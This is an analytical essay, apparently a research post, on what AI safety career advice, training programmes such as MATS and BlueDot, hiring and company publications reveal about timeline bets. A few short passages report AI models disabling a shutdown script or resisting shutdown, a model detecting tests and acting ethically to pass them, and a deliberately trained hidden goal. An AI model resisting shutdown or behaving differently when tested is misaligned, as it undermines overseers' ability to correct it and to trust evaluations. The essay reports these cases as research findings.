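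His three-month route consists of a crash course in the field, conversations with people who work in it, many applications and a small project to show employers. Some people get a job or a fellowship at the end. He advises those who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. In the slowest version, someone applies for three months, works elsewhere for two years, applies for another three months and then takes a two-year fellowship. Someone who started this in May 2026 would finish in late 2030. Following the advice can therefore take anywhere from three months to four and a half years, depending on whether the person gets hired early.

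Todd's account of his own career is more informative about timelines, because he compares the same two options at different times. Around 2016, he and his colleagues told readers it was a good time to work on AI, but he chose to keep building the effective altruism movement because that suited his skills and the movement's members could later move to whatever problem proved most urgent. As he came to expect AI sooner, he thought the case for working on it directly grew stronger, and he has done so for the past few years. He almost wishes he had followed his own advice in 2016, since many who did now hold senior positions.

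### For and against a PhD

Some argue against a PhD because it is slow and often a poor place to do AI safety research. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctoral programme in Germany, says the degree takes three to seven years, a long time for anyone who thinks AI might come soon. Its other arguments have little to do with dates. Academics often can't afford the computing power for experiments on the largest models, and they learn late which problems matter to AI companies. Students may wait months for feedback, and many become unhappy. Employers in AI safety care more about good work than degrees, and the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree.

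Unlike other training, a PhD also lets students pursue their own ideas, see many of them fail and gradually learn to choose better ones. Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives are usually much worse at producing research leads, who set a direction for others to follow. He does not recommend a PhD for most roles, and says that someone who wants to carry out experiments well should join a good engineering team.

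bilalchughtai (2024) makes a more limited case in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. Junior researchers who have finished a short training programme and have no firm plans should apply, because an application takes from a few days to a few weeks and gives them an option for the following year. A PhD offers steadier funding than independent research, and government agencies value the qualification. A student who comes to expect AI sooner can leave, though her supervisor may be annoyed.

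80,000 Hours says in its guide that the decision whether to do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines, even though the organisation rearranged its own work around them. It argues that people differ so much in how well a PhD suits them that choosing the right path usually matters more than a few years' delay. It also points out that people on any career path spend their first years learning, so a PhD delays useful work by less than its full length.

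### Where the choice flips

Lawsen tested the claim with an early 2023 forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years later, and a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, had already arrived. Excluding that 9% raises the chance of arrival after January 2029 to 41/91, or 45%. If work became worthless once AGI arrived, a six-year delay for a PhD would preserve 45% of a career's value, so the PhD would be worthwhile if it made the person at least 2.2 times as effective.

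A fuller calculation counts the years of work on each path. Someone can retrain for one year or do a PhD for five, and AI will arrive either four years from now or fifteen. If she retrains, she works for three years before an early arrival or fourteen before a late one. If she does the PhD, she has no time to work before an early arrival and ten years before a late one. Assume that each year after the PhD is worth two years of the work she would do after retraining. If q is the probability of late arrival, the expected values are:

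retraining = 3(1 − q) + 14q = 3 + 11q

PhD = 20q

The two options are equally good when 9q = 3, where q is the chance of late arrival, so the PhD is better if q is above 33%. Different assumptions change this threshold a lot.

| Assumption | Chance of late arrival above which the PhD is better |
|---|---|
| Each year after the PhD is worth 1.5 years after retraining | 75% |
| Worth 2 years | 33% |
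| Worth 3 years | 16% |
| Worth 2 years, but work before an early arrival has three times the leverage | 60% |
| Worth 2 years, and the student does research at half the retrained rate from her third year | 21% |

If a year of work after the PhD is worth less than 1.4 years of work after retraining, retraining is better even when late arrival is certain. The value of the PhD to a particular person can therefore matter more than a large difference in forecasts, which supports 80,000 Hours' view. Two advisers who both give late arrival a 50% chance would disagree about the PhD if one thought it made a student 1.5 times as effective and the other thought it made her twice as effective.

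Ryan Greenblatt's rough probabilities show how close the choice can be. They put a 60% chance on the key decisions about AI coming after 2032, the year a student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 would finish. That is well above the threshold of 33%, but the threshold rises to 60% if early work has three times the leverage. The comparison is rough, and it overstates the case for the PhD because a third of that 60% falls in 2033–2036, when she would have had little time to use her training.

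Larger gains in effectiveness can justify slow training even for people who expect AI soon. A graduate might choose between starting useful work today and spending ten years reaching a government post where she would be ten times as effective. With the same two arrival dates, the slow path is better if the chance of late arrival is above about 10%. The true threshold is higher, because she would also gain influence over time if she started today. Still, an adviser could recommend a decade in government while thinking that AI will probably arrive in four years.

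### Why advice misleads

Advisers write for readers who might change their plans. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* addresses students drifting into one, while bilalchughtai addresses people who have no better offer. Both could be right and rest on the same forecast. As with any single choice, an outsider can infer a limit on the adviser's probabilities only by knowing what the reader would otherwise have done.

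Advice may also correct for what other people neglect. An adviser might want a field of 1,000 people to divide its effort equally between early and late arrival, but find that only 300 of them work on early arrival. She could balance the field at 700 out of 1,400 by telling the next 400 newcomers to work on early arrival. All her advice would then favour early arrival, though she wanted an even split. A reader who replied to Lawsen thought leverage could justify splitting effort 70/15/15 between early, middle and late arrival even if each had a 33% chance.

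Advice to train slowly can be misleading in the same way. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Ryan Kidd (2023) worried that newcomers were rushing into work for early arrival without the skills to contribute. He suggested that they write separate plans for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, estimate how much good each would do, multiply by the chance of that date and follow the plan with the highest score. One commenter gave the example of someone who thinks early arrival is seven times as likely as late arrival but expects to have eight times as much impact if it comes late. By Kidd's method, she should prepare for late arrival, though she gives it only a one-in-eight chance. The commenter had often heard aspiring researchers say they were choosing a PhD because they could do almost nothing if AI came soon, which is also the reasoning of the theorist who expects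 AI by the end of 2027.

Career advice also depends on which jobs need filling. Todd emphasises operations and communications because organisations told 80,000 Hours in surveys that they were short of people with those skills. The 80,000 Hours technical guide has less concrete advice about theoretical research because there are fewer jobs in it, so it would be a mistake to read the brief treatment of theory as a sign of short timelines.

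Career advice can also stay the same after the forecast behind it changes. 80,000 Hours first published the technical guide in 2023, and its section on PhDs still says that transformative AI is plausible by the end of the 2030s. The organisation has since changed the forecast on its strategy page from AGI by 2030 to AGI within the next decade.

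## Reading training programmes and hiring

People who run training programmes have to decide for each new intake how long to teach, what to teach and whom to ask as mentors. Employers make similar decisions whenever they advertise a job. These choices are therefore more up to date than the advice in careers guides, but they are harder to interpret, because the same short course for beginners can prepare people whether AI arrives early or late.

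### What to record about a programme

An outsider should record a programme's length, the time from entry to first paid work, the share of the syllabus that is specific to current language models, the number of mentors working on each research agenda, and what the organisers have changed since the last edition.

A programme's length is the easiest feature to find and the least informative. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, will last 12 weeks in winter 2027. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, also lasts 12 weeks, but university courses last about that long regardless of anyone's views on AI. The course is much more theoretical than MATS. Its tenth week covers utility theory, causal models of incentives, power-seeking and corrigibility, all of which students can learn without a model checkpoint.

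The time from application to paid work is harder to work out. MATS closed applications for its winter fellowship on 6 September 2026. The fellowship runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. They receive $6,400 a month from the start, but this is a stipend, not a salary, so a first job could come 7 to 19 months after the deadline. The later dates are more typical, because about three-quarters of fellows go on to the extension, according to MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

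Programmes also feed into one another. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free, 30-hour online course. BlueDot suggests MATS and ARENA as next steps. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the machine learning engineering that safety experiments need. Kidd recommends ARENA and similar programmes to people who want to strengthen their MATS applications. Someone who took BlueDot's course over six days in August 2026, got into MATS and stayed for the longest extension would be looking for a job in April 2028. An outsider who coded each programme separately would miss how long the whole path takes.

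Organisers' own figures for how quickly people find work need checking too. BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. It also says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, more than the usual estimate of the number of people in the whole field. Either the 25% describes a small group of graduates or many of the roles are outside AI safety.

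### How BlueDot's syllabus changed

BlueDot's course has changed enough since 2022 to show a trend. Richard Ngo's edition, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, had seven weekly topics after an optional introduction to machine learning. The first three weeks covered the arguments for worrying about AGI. The next three covered learning from human feedback, splitting tasks up so that people can supervise them, and interpretability. The last week covered agent foundations, governance and careers. Ngo told participants that most of the content didn't depend on strong claims about when AGI would arise.

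Agent foundations had its own unit in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, but by March 2024 it was no longer on the list of sessions that BlueDot gave participants. *Developmental Interpretability*, a copy of BlueDot's handout on topics its October 2024 course left out, explains that most of the course dealt with research on today's kinds of AI (neural networks trained by gradient descent), although it was unclear whether people would keep building AI that way. BlueDot's staff evidently knew that they were relying on the present architecture.

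The current course has six units. Those on training, evaluations and interpretability depend on current language models. The unit on limiting harm is debatable, since some defences would work against any AI. The other two introduce the problem and help students choose what to do next. Three or four of the six units therefore depend on current language models, or 50 to 67%. In the 2022 edition it was two or three weeks out of seven, or 29 to 43%, depending on whether splitting up tasks counts. Measured by the study times in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*, the current course's share is higher, at 61 to 80%, partly because the introductory unit has no times listed.

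In 2022 the course took about two months, plus several weeks for a project. Students can now finish it in six days, but they study for slightly longer in total, since the earlier course required only about three and a half hours a week, or roughly 25 hours before the project. The course is shorter because there is less time between classes and because BlueDot has moved the project into a separate follow-up, described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*. Students can also take the same course over six weeks, so they choose the pace.

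BlueDot Impact has sometimes given the speed of AI as a reason for offering short courses. Its *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024) said that both AI and the need for capable people were evolving fast. That stated reason is better evidence of a timeline bet than the course's length, though advertisers tend to stress urgency anyway.

Some courses still teach theory, though BlueDot no longer does. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields* considered designing a separate course on agent foundations, reusing material from the week that BlueDot had dropped. The Fields Academy course draws on another specialist curriculum, the Iliad Intensive. Anyone who tracked only BlueDot would record theory as abandoned, when some of it had moved to courses for mathematicians.

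### MATS as an index fund

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution's host, Nathan Labenz, that he prefers not to voice strong opinions about arrival dates because MATS, like an index fund, spreads its support across people working from many different accounts of how research might help. For dates, MATS relies on forecasting platforms. Kidd took 2033 as a central estimate, from a Metaculus question that he thinks comes down to whether an AI can pass as human in a two-hour test against determined questioners. He also believed Metaculus gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2028.

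He added that people should "front load" their concern to the years before 2033, because if AI came sooner, there would be less time for research and policy and it might be more dangerous. He had not surveyed MATS's mentors, but expected them to give much the same answers.

Even an index fund reflects investors' bets, because it holds each company in proportion to its market value. If investors overvalue technology shares, the fund owns too many of them. Likewise, a training programme that copied the field would copy any bet the field had made. Whether MATS does this depends on how it chooses its mentors, and it has published an unusual amount about that.

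MATS began as a bet on alignment theory. The trial described in SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* aimed to get more people working on it, and Hubinger was the only mentor. (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran the programme at first.) By the winter of 2022 the mentors included theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, as well as experimenters such as Neel Nanda. A year later, interpretability featured in 52% of fellows' final presentations. MATS decided this was too much and planned to shift its portfolio away from interpretability.

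For winter 2024–25, 12 advisers from research organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated 87 applicants to be MATS mentors. MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, then chose some with 5 to 7 to make the research more varied. It published how many people applied in each area, so outsiders can see what it turned down.

| Track | Mentors accepted, winter 2024–25 | Share of mentors | Share of fellows | Share in January 2026 |
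|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 11 of 18 (61%) | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Evaluations | 8 of 14 (57%) | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 7 of 24 (29%) | 18% | 23% | 26% |
| Governance | 6 of 15 (40%) | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Agency | 6 of 15 (40%) | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Security | No separate track | – | – | 9% |

The last column gives the rough figures that Kidd quoted to Labenz, which may refer to either mentors or fellows. "Agency" is the track closest to theory. It covers agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and, more recently, whether AI could be sentient.

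MATS accepted agency mentors at close to the average rate of 44%, a higher rate than for interpretability mentors. The agency track is small mainly because few people applied to teach in it. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, which might have counted against applicants in that area, but MATS chose some of the lower-rated mentors partly to correct for such biases.

For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams, each with one or more mentors, in seven tracks. Many streams appear in more than one track. The empirical track has 34 and the theory track has 6, but 4 of those 6 are also in the empirical track. Only the Alignment Research Center and Ngo offer theory alone. Theory makes up 11% of all streams if a coder includes the shared ones and 4% if not. Streams differ in size, so these percentages are not shares of fellows.

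### Does the mix fit the stated dates?

Kidd's central estimate implies a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after 2033. Suppose agency research pays off only in that case, while everything else MATS supports is useful whenever AGI arrives. If returns are logarithmic and effort has equal leverage in both cases, agency research should get half as much effort as all the other tracks together, or a third of the total. It gets about 12%. That share would be right if effort had about six times as much leverage when AGI arrives before 2033 as when it arrives later.

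This is a large multiplier for someone who spoke only of front-loading concern, but it depends on counting all research outside agency as quick to pay off. Kidd describes some of the interpretability streams, such as those from the research groups Timaeus and Simplex, as closer to moonshots. If a third of the interpretability work is also slow, the late share rises to about 21%, and a multiplier of just under three is enough. Some agency research could pay off early, which would raise the multiplier again. The mix therefore leans towards early arrival, as Kidd's remarks suggest, but it can't be used to tell how strongly.

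MATS still supports more theory than the field appears to. In January it had about two people in evaluations for each one in agency, while the count of the field's research agendas had a ratio of around 12 to 1. Kidd defended this breadth by saying that the field has too often committed entirely to the agenda that looks best at the time. In 2023 he had advised aspiring researchers to do something close to that with their own careers. The two positions are compatible because a programme can cover many dates by admitting people who each concentrate on one.

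Other programmes may fill a gap in MATS's portfolio. Kidd said the share of governance researchers had hardly changed in two years, partly because GovAI, the Horizon Fellowship and others already train people for governance work, and partly because the selection committee has tended to rate governance proposals lower. An outsider would have to count those other programmes too before concluding that the field neglects governance.

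MATS plans less far ahead than its central estimate of when AI will arrive. In 2024 it described its approach as "greedy", meaning that it focused on the next programme and would rarely save money for later ones. It said this was because the best applicants it rejected were already very good, so extra money could do a lot of good immediately. Its short planning horizon may therefore not be a sign of urgency.

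### How many people work in the field

Training and hiring figures mean little without the size of the field. The usual estimate comes from Stephen McAleese, who put the field at 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. He guessed each organisation's figure from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

Readers objected that McAleese's count covers the staff of AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. It leaves out academics who do the same research without using the label, and probably many people at Chinese institutes. Another reader noted that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years, with the number of technical researchers in 2016 going from fewer than 50 to more than 100. If he keeps finding people he missed, the true number today could be 50 to 100% higher than his count. He also seems to overcount in places. A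 member of one Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the total.

The curve McAleese fitted to the data on technical staff shows growth of 21% a year, which is probably an underestimate. He uses each organisation's present number of staff for every year since it began, so all 30 people he lists at Google DeepMind count from 2010. That makes the field look bigger in the past than it was. However, the rise from 400 staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 overstates the growth, because he included more organisations in 2025.

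The 2025 figures seem to be the latest full count. If technical staff have kept growing at 21% and other staff at McAleese's estimate of 30%, the field now has about 1,400 full-time equivalents.

MATS's records provide a rough check on McAleese's estimates. MATS had 446 alumni in January 2026 and now reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That is about 335 people, or 30% of McAleese's total for the whole field and 56% of his technical total. One programme may have trained that many of the field's researchers, but the figure of 335 is easier to believe if the field is larger than he thought. Some alumni also work independently on grants, so a list of organisations would miss them.

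Applications are a poor guide to the field's growth. Kidd said applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70% a year and thought BlueDot's were growing by about 370%, while the field was growing by about 25%. Most of the extra applicants don't get in. MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24, and by January 2026 it was accepting about 5% of those who filled in the first form. A coder should count places, because applications mainly show what students hope to do.

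### What to record about hiring

For each job, an outsider should note the seniority, the contract length, the balance between research and engineering skills, and whether the person would need years of training to be useful. Each of these can look like evidence about arrival dates but has another common explanation.

| What employers do | Why it resembles a bet on early arrival | Another explanation |
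|---|---|---|
| Hire only senior people | There is no time to train juniors | Nobody is free to supervise them |
| Offer contracts of a few months | Plans may not outlast the year | The contract is a trial, or a grant is about to end |
| Look for engineers | Experiments on current models need them now | The organisation has more ideas than people to test them |
| Create no posts that need years of training | The training would finish too late | The organisation is too small to wait |

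The best evidence on seniority comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organisations told him they had plenty of promising juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. They therefore hired people who could work almost unaided, and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. The organisations that could have absorbed more staff were some of the larger ones, but internal limits on headcount restricted their hiring. This pattern doesn't require a belief in early arrival, because any field that has grown quickly has few experienced people for each beginner.

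Kidd gave the same explanation from the applicant's side. Organisations have money and vacancies, but each new person takes up a manager's time, and some managers at AI companies already manage 10 to 20 people. Employers want recruits who can soon lead research. People who have retrained for a few months often can't find a job, even though people in the field complain of a talent shortage.

MATS sorts technical researchers into three types. Connectors turn theoretical ideas into new lines of experiment, iterators develop an existing line by running experiments, and amplifiers manage people and projects. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS reported that safety teams at the big AI companies and organisations with fewer than 10 staff wanted iterators most, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers. An organisation that advertises for a research manager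 is therefore more likely to have grown than to have changed its forecast.

Coding agents are changing these preferences. Kidd expects amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two, because agents reduce the technical skill a researcher needs and leave management as the bottleneck. A majority of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Both predictions imply less demand for people who mainly carry out other people's ideas. Organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers got more out of the agents than juniors, who often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite.

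Employers are offering fewer engineering jobs and more jobs for people with research judgement because they expect AI to improve quickly. An outsider could easily misread this as a move from quick experiments to slow, fundamental work, and so as a bet on late arrival. The same advertisements could have meant something quite different in 2020, when no AI could have done the engineering.

When a commenter asked whether anyone had checked the predictions in MATS's 2024 report, MATS said it had not done so formally but thought the three types had held up. Until someone formally checks them, an employer's current vacancies are better evidence than its expectations about whom it will want to hire in two years.

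### Why training juniors is ambiguous

Training juniors looks like a bet on late AI arrival because they need time to become good, though a course as short as six days looks like a bet on early arrival because it wastes no time. BlueDot and MATS show both signs, since they teach beginners for a short time in the hope that they will contribute for many years.

The contradiction disappears if we consider how long a person's work will be useful, rather than how long the course lasts. A short course makes someone useful sooner, but it is a bet on AI arriving early only if it teaches methods that won't work on later models, or if it replaces a better long course.

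Juniors can also make up for the time spent training them sooner than people might expect. Suppose a junior researcher takes up a fifth of a senior colleague's time for a year and produces nothing, then does half as much work as that colleague. She would make up the lost senior time in about five months, so an employer who hired her in January 2027 would come out ahead from about June 2028. If she needed three years of supervision at the same rate, the date would be early 2031. Only an employer very confident of AI within eighteen months would refuse a junior who needed one year of supervision because of timelines, though even an employer who expected AI to arrive late might refuse her if the senior staff had no time to spare.

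In winter 2023–24, 95% of MATS's mentors said that taking another fellow would slow down their own projects. But they also thought that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year, and that 77% could publish as first author at a top conference. If they were right, many junior researchers can contribute in time even if AI arrives fairly early.

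Money and calendars also affect the length of a programme. With a fixed budget, each extra week per person leaves fewer places for others. BlueDot can offer its course free partly because students meet online in groups of about eight and do half the work alone. Besides the stipend, MATS provides housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, so an extra month for one technical fellow can cost more than $22,000. When it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, it could afford about 18 more fellows.

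MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship lasted 10 weeks, two fewer than the one that follows it. MATS was running three fellowships in a year for the first time, and the autumn one ended on 4 December, before the holidays (MATS, 2026). Employers disagree about whether such programmes should be longer or shorter. Some told Teichman that three months was often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many candidates. Both groups wanted to avoid hiring the wrong person, and neither gave an AI arrival date as their reason.

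## Other reasons to work on current language models

Researchers can have reasons to study current language models that don't depend on when AI arrives. Some want quick results, and others have a job that gives them early access to a new model. Either reason leads to much the same experiments as a bet on early arrival. To tell whether a researcher is making that bet, an outsider has to ask what she would do if her forecast changed and everything else stayed the same.

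### Quick feedback and easier problems

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in 2025 that working in AI safety had changed completely. For years, most people in the field had either theorised about alignment or tried to persuade others to care, with little feedback. Now there was plenty of concrete work ready to start, and almost any skill could be used. On this account, people moved to current models because they could finally do something useful with them, and they could have done so even if they believed transformative AI was thirty years away.

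Karnofsky mentions tractability and feedback speed (how soon a researcher learns whether an idea works) as two attractions, but they don't always go together. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, describes a case of quick feedback with little progress. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which map a model's internal activity. The researchers could easily measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduced that activity, and they found designs that scored better. But they didn't know what a better score meant for their goal, and they felt the first six months had taught them little about whether the approach would work.

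A researcher who works on current language models to get feedback would keep running experiments even if she learned that AI was twenty years away. She might also take up mathematics if a computer could check her proofs as she wrote them. Someone betting on early arrival can do work that gives no feedback, as long as it is ready in time. For example, a planner who writes an emergency protocol for one company won't find out whether it works until there is an emergency.

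### Studying the kind of AI people know how to build

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued in 2016 for studying "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that people build with roughly the methods they already have, without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence. He thought such AGI was possible, that nobody would know how to align it, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach people how. Researchers could therefore start on the problem immediately instead of waiting to see what powerful AI looked like.

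This argument is about what kind of AI will arrive, and only indirectly about when. A researcher who accepts it would keep studying neural networks if her median arrival date moved from 2030 to 2045, but would have to reconsider if the best systems stopped being neural networks. Someone who studied them only because she expected AI by 2030 would have reason to stop once her median date moved.

People who expect AI soon often also expect it to resemble current language models, because AI that needs no new ideas could arrive sooner than AI that does. The Google DeepMind team expects that if AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. It also considers trying hard to understand the most advanced models of the day a fairly safe policy, since researchers can switch to new models if the design changes. It concedes that anyone who expects transformative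 AI to be wildly different from current models will be less excited about nearly all experimental safety work.

### Assuming early arrival as a method

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI strategy nearcasting*, proposed answering strategic questions as if transformative AI would arrive in a world much like today's. He was making grants at the time and had found that some actions would help if events went one way and do harm if they went another. To choose between them, he needed to know, for example, how serious the threat from misaligned AI was. Such questions are hard to answer about an event that may be an unknown number of decades away, but assuming particular companies, technology and politics makes them easier.

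One nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year by training a model with human feedback on many kinds of task. The question is how Magma should align the model. Any answer has to use techniques that exist or nearly exist, so the resulting research proposals look like those of someone who expects transformative AI next year. Marius Hobbhahn's plan for arrival by 2027 has a similar form, but he wanted companies to carry it out, whereas a nearcast can be worthwhile just for making a vague question precise.

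The assumed date in a nearcast moves forward with the calendar. Someone who made a nearcast in 2022 can repeat the exercise in 2030, again imagining a company about to succeed with that year's methods, without feeling that she was wrong the first time. If she had bet that AI would arrive in 2023, she would have had to explain why it didn't.

Nearcasting still depends partly on forecasts. Karnofsky later said that much of the case for working out plans and research problems in advance depends on the theory that things could move a lot faster than anyone expects. If everyone knew that AI was forty years away, few people would plan for Magma. The method therefore requires some chance of early arrival, but the chance can be small.

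### Access to models and the pull of employers

Researchers can only experiment on models they can access. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that their work is less relevant without that access. Some company employees report having little more access than academics do, but the belief still affects where people work. Pay does too, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

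Access to models also shapes what researchers study. A Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning showed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. The DeepMind team couldn't properly investigate those models because OpenAI doesn't publish them. The team's focus on Gemini therefore reflects where its members work and isn't evidence of when they expect AI to arrive.

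In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they will get checkpoints, source code and training data where their assessments need them, and that Apollo is sending six people for four months. He notes that this is less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even so, these groups will probably study OpenAI's training much more closely in 2027 than in 2026, even if nobody changes their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. If access explains what people work on, we should see them change topics when they change employers or when a company gives them access.

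### What companies published between 2022 and 2024

Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some kinds of safety research to others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts each paper into the best-fitting of nine approaches and lists two others on which the companies had published nothing.

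| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train AI on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge its work | 31 (39%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 (24%) |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 (13%) |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 (11%) |
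| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether AI seeks power, and inhibit it | 3 (4%) |
| Honest AI | Make AI report its beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 (4%) |
| Safety by design | Build new kinds of AI that are safe by construction | 2 (3%) |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 (3%) |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create misbehaving models on purpose, in order to study them | 1 (1%) |
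| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each approach. They considered reputation, compliance with regulation, and whether the research would make products more useful. By these criteria, companies have good reason to train models with human feedback. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers, so a company would want it even if it expected transformative AI in 2060.

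In 31 months, the three companies published no papers on control, one of the clearest preparations for early arrival. A field betting heavily on early arrival would presumably have put some effort into it, so the commercial explanation fits better than a timeline bet does. This is only weak evidence, because control was still a new idea explored mostly outside the companies, and companies may keep such methods secret so that nobody learns how to defeat them.

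Usefulness in products doesn't explain all 31 papers on human feedback either. That approach includes debate, in which two AIs criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Researchers developed debate for AI whose work people can no longer check without help, and in 2024 it was too immature to help with products.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little extra incentive to work on model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design. Researchers at Anthropic were already working on model organisms and have continued anyway. In one later experiment, they trained a hidden goal into a model, then had colleagues who didn't know the goal try to discover it. Delaney and colleagues left employees' and managers' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of research. Those values, and perhaps beliefs about arrival dates,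 seem to explain at least some of what companies do.

### Avoiding slow journals

Some researchers avoid journals because they expect AGI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who thinks AGI will take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. If most of the field thought this way, its publishing habits would be a sign of short timelines.

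But machine learning researchers in general, including many with no particular view on AGI, have largely abandoned journals for preprints. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference takes place. Hobbhahn complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow when the leading models change so quickly. His complaint would be just as reasonable if those models were going to keep changing for another thirty years. Peer review is also unreliable, since some overworked academics now use ChatGPT to do it for them.

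In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing in the ordinary places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these reasons is about when AI will arrive. Researchers in agent foundations also often publish on forums, even though their work needs fifteen years, which suggests that haste isn't the main cause.

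Publishing habits can also affect what people study. A researcher who posts results online can respond to a new model within weeks, which favours small experiments on that model. A former OpenAI employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff at the company who read papers for anything unflattering. People who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. An outsider's count of published work by topic therefore partly reflects what a company's communications staff will accept.

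Researchers may also follow fashion when they choose what to study. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders associated with them. Despite that interest, one of the best-known interpretability teams has changed direction and published its reasons at length.

### Why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course

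Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In September 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that this ambition was probably dead because the technical and practical obstacles were too great. That December, the team announced a move to "pragmatic interpretability". It now starts from a problem that matters for AGI and looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that would show progress on the problem. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30–60 FTEs work on this agenda, enough to affect any count of the field.

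The team's main example is Anthropic's test of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, in which the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on just one pair of prompts to find a pattern that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this method.

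Some of the team's reasons for the change have nothing to do with timelines. The team says it wants its work to pay off within about ten years, which is easy to mistake for a bet on early arrival, but it adds that this isn't only a point about timelines.

| Reason | Type | If AGI were twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make faster progress, and fool themselves less, when they test ideas often | Feedback | Unchanged, as the team itself says |
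| Complete reverse-engineering has made disappointing progress | Tractability | Still a reason, but there would be more time to persist |
| Newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as noticing tests | Tractability | Unchanged |
| Interpretability researchers have skills that suit neglected safety problems | Comparative advantage | Unchanged |
| AGI may come in two to five years, and that is the most important case to influence | Timeline and leverage | Gone |
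| If AGI comes soon, it will probably resemble current models | Timeline and type of AI | Much weaker |

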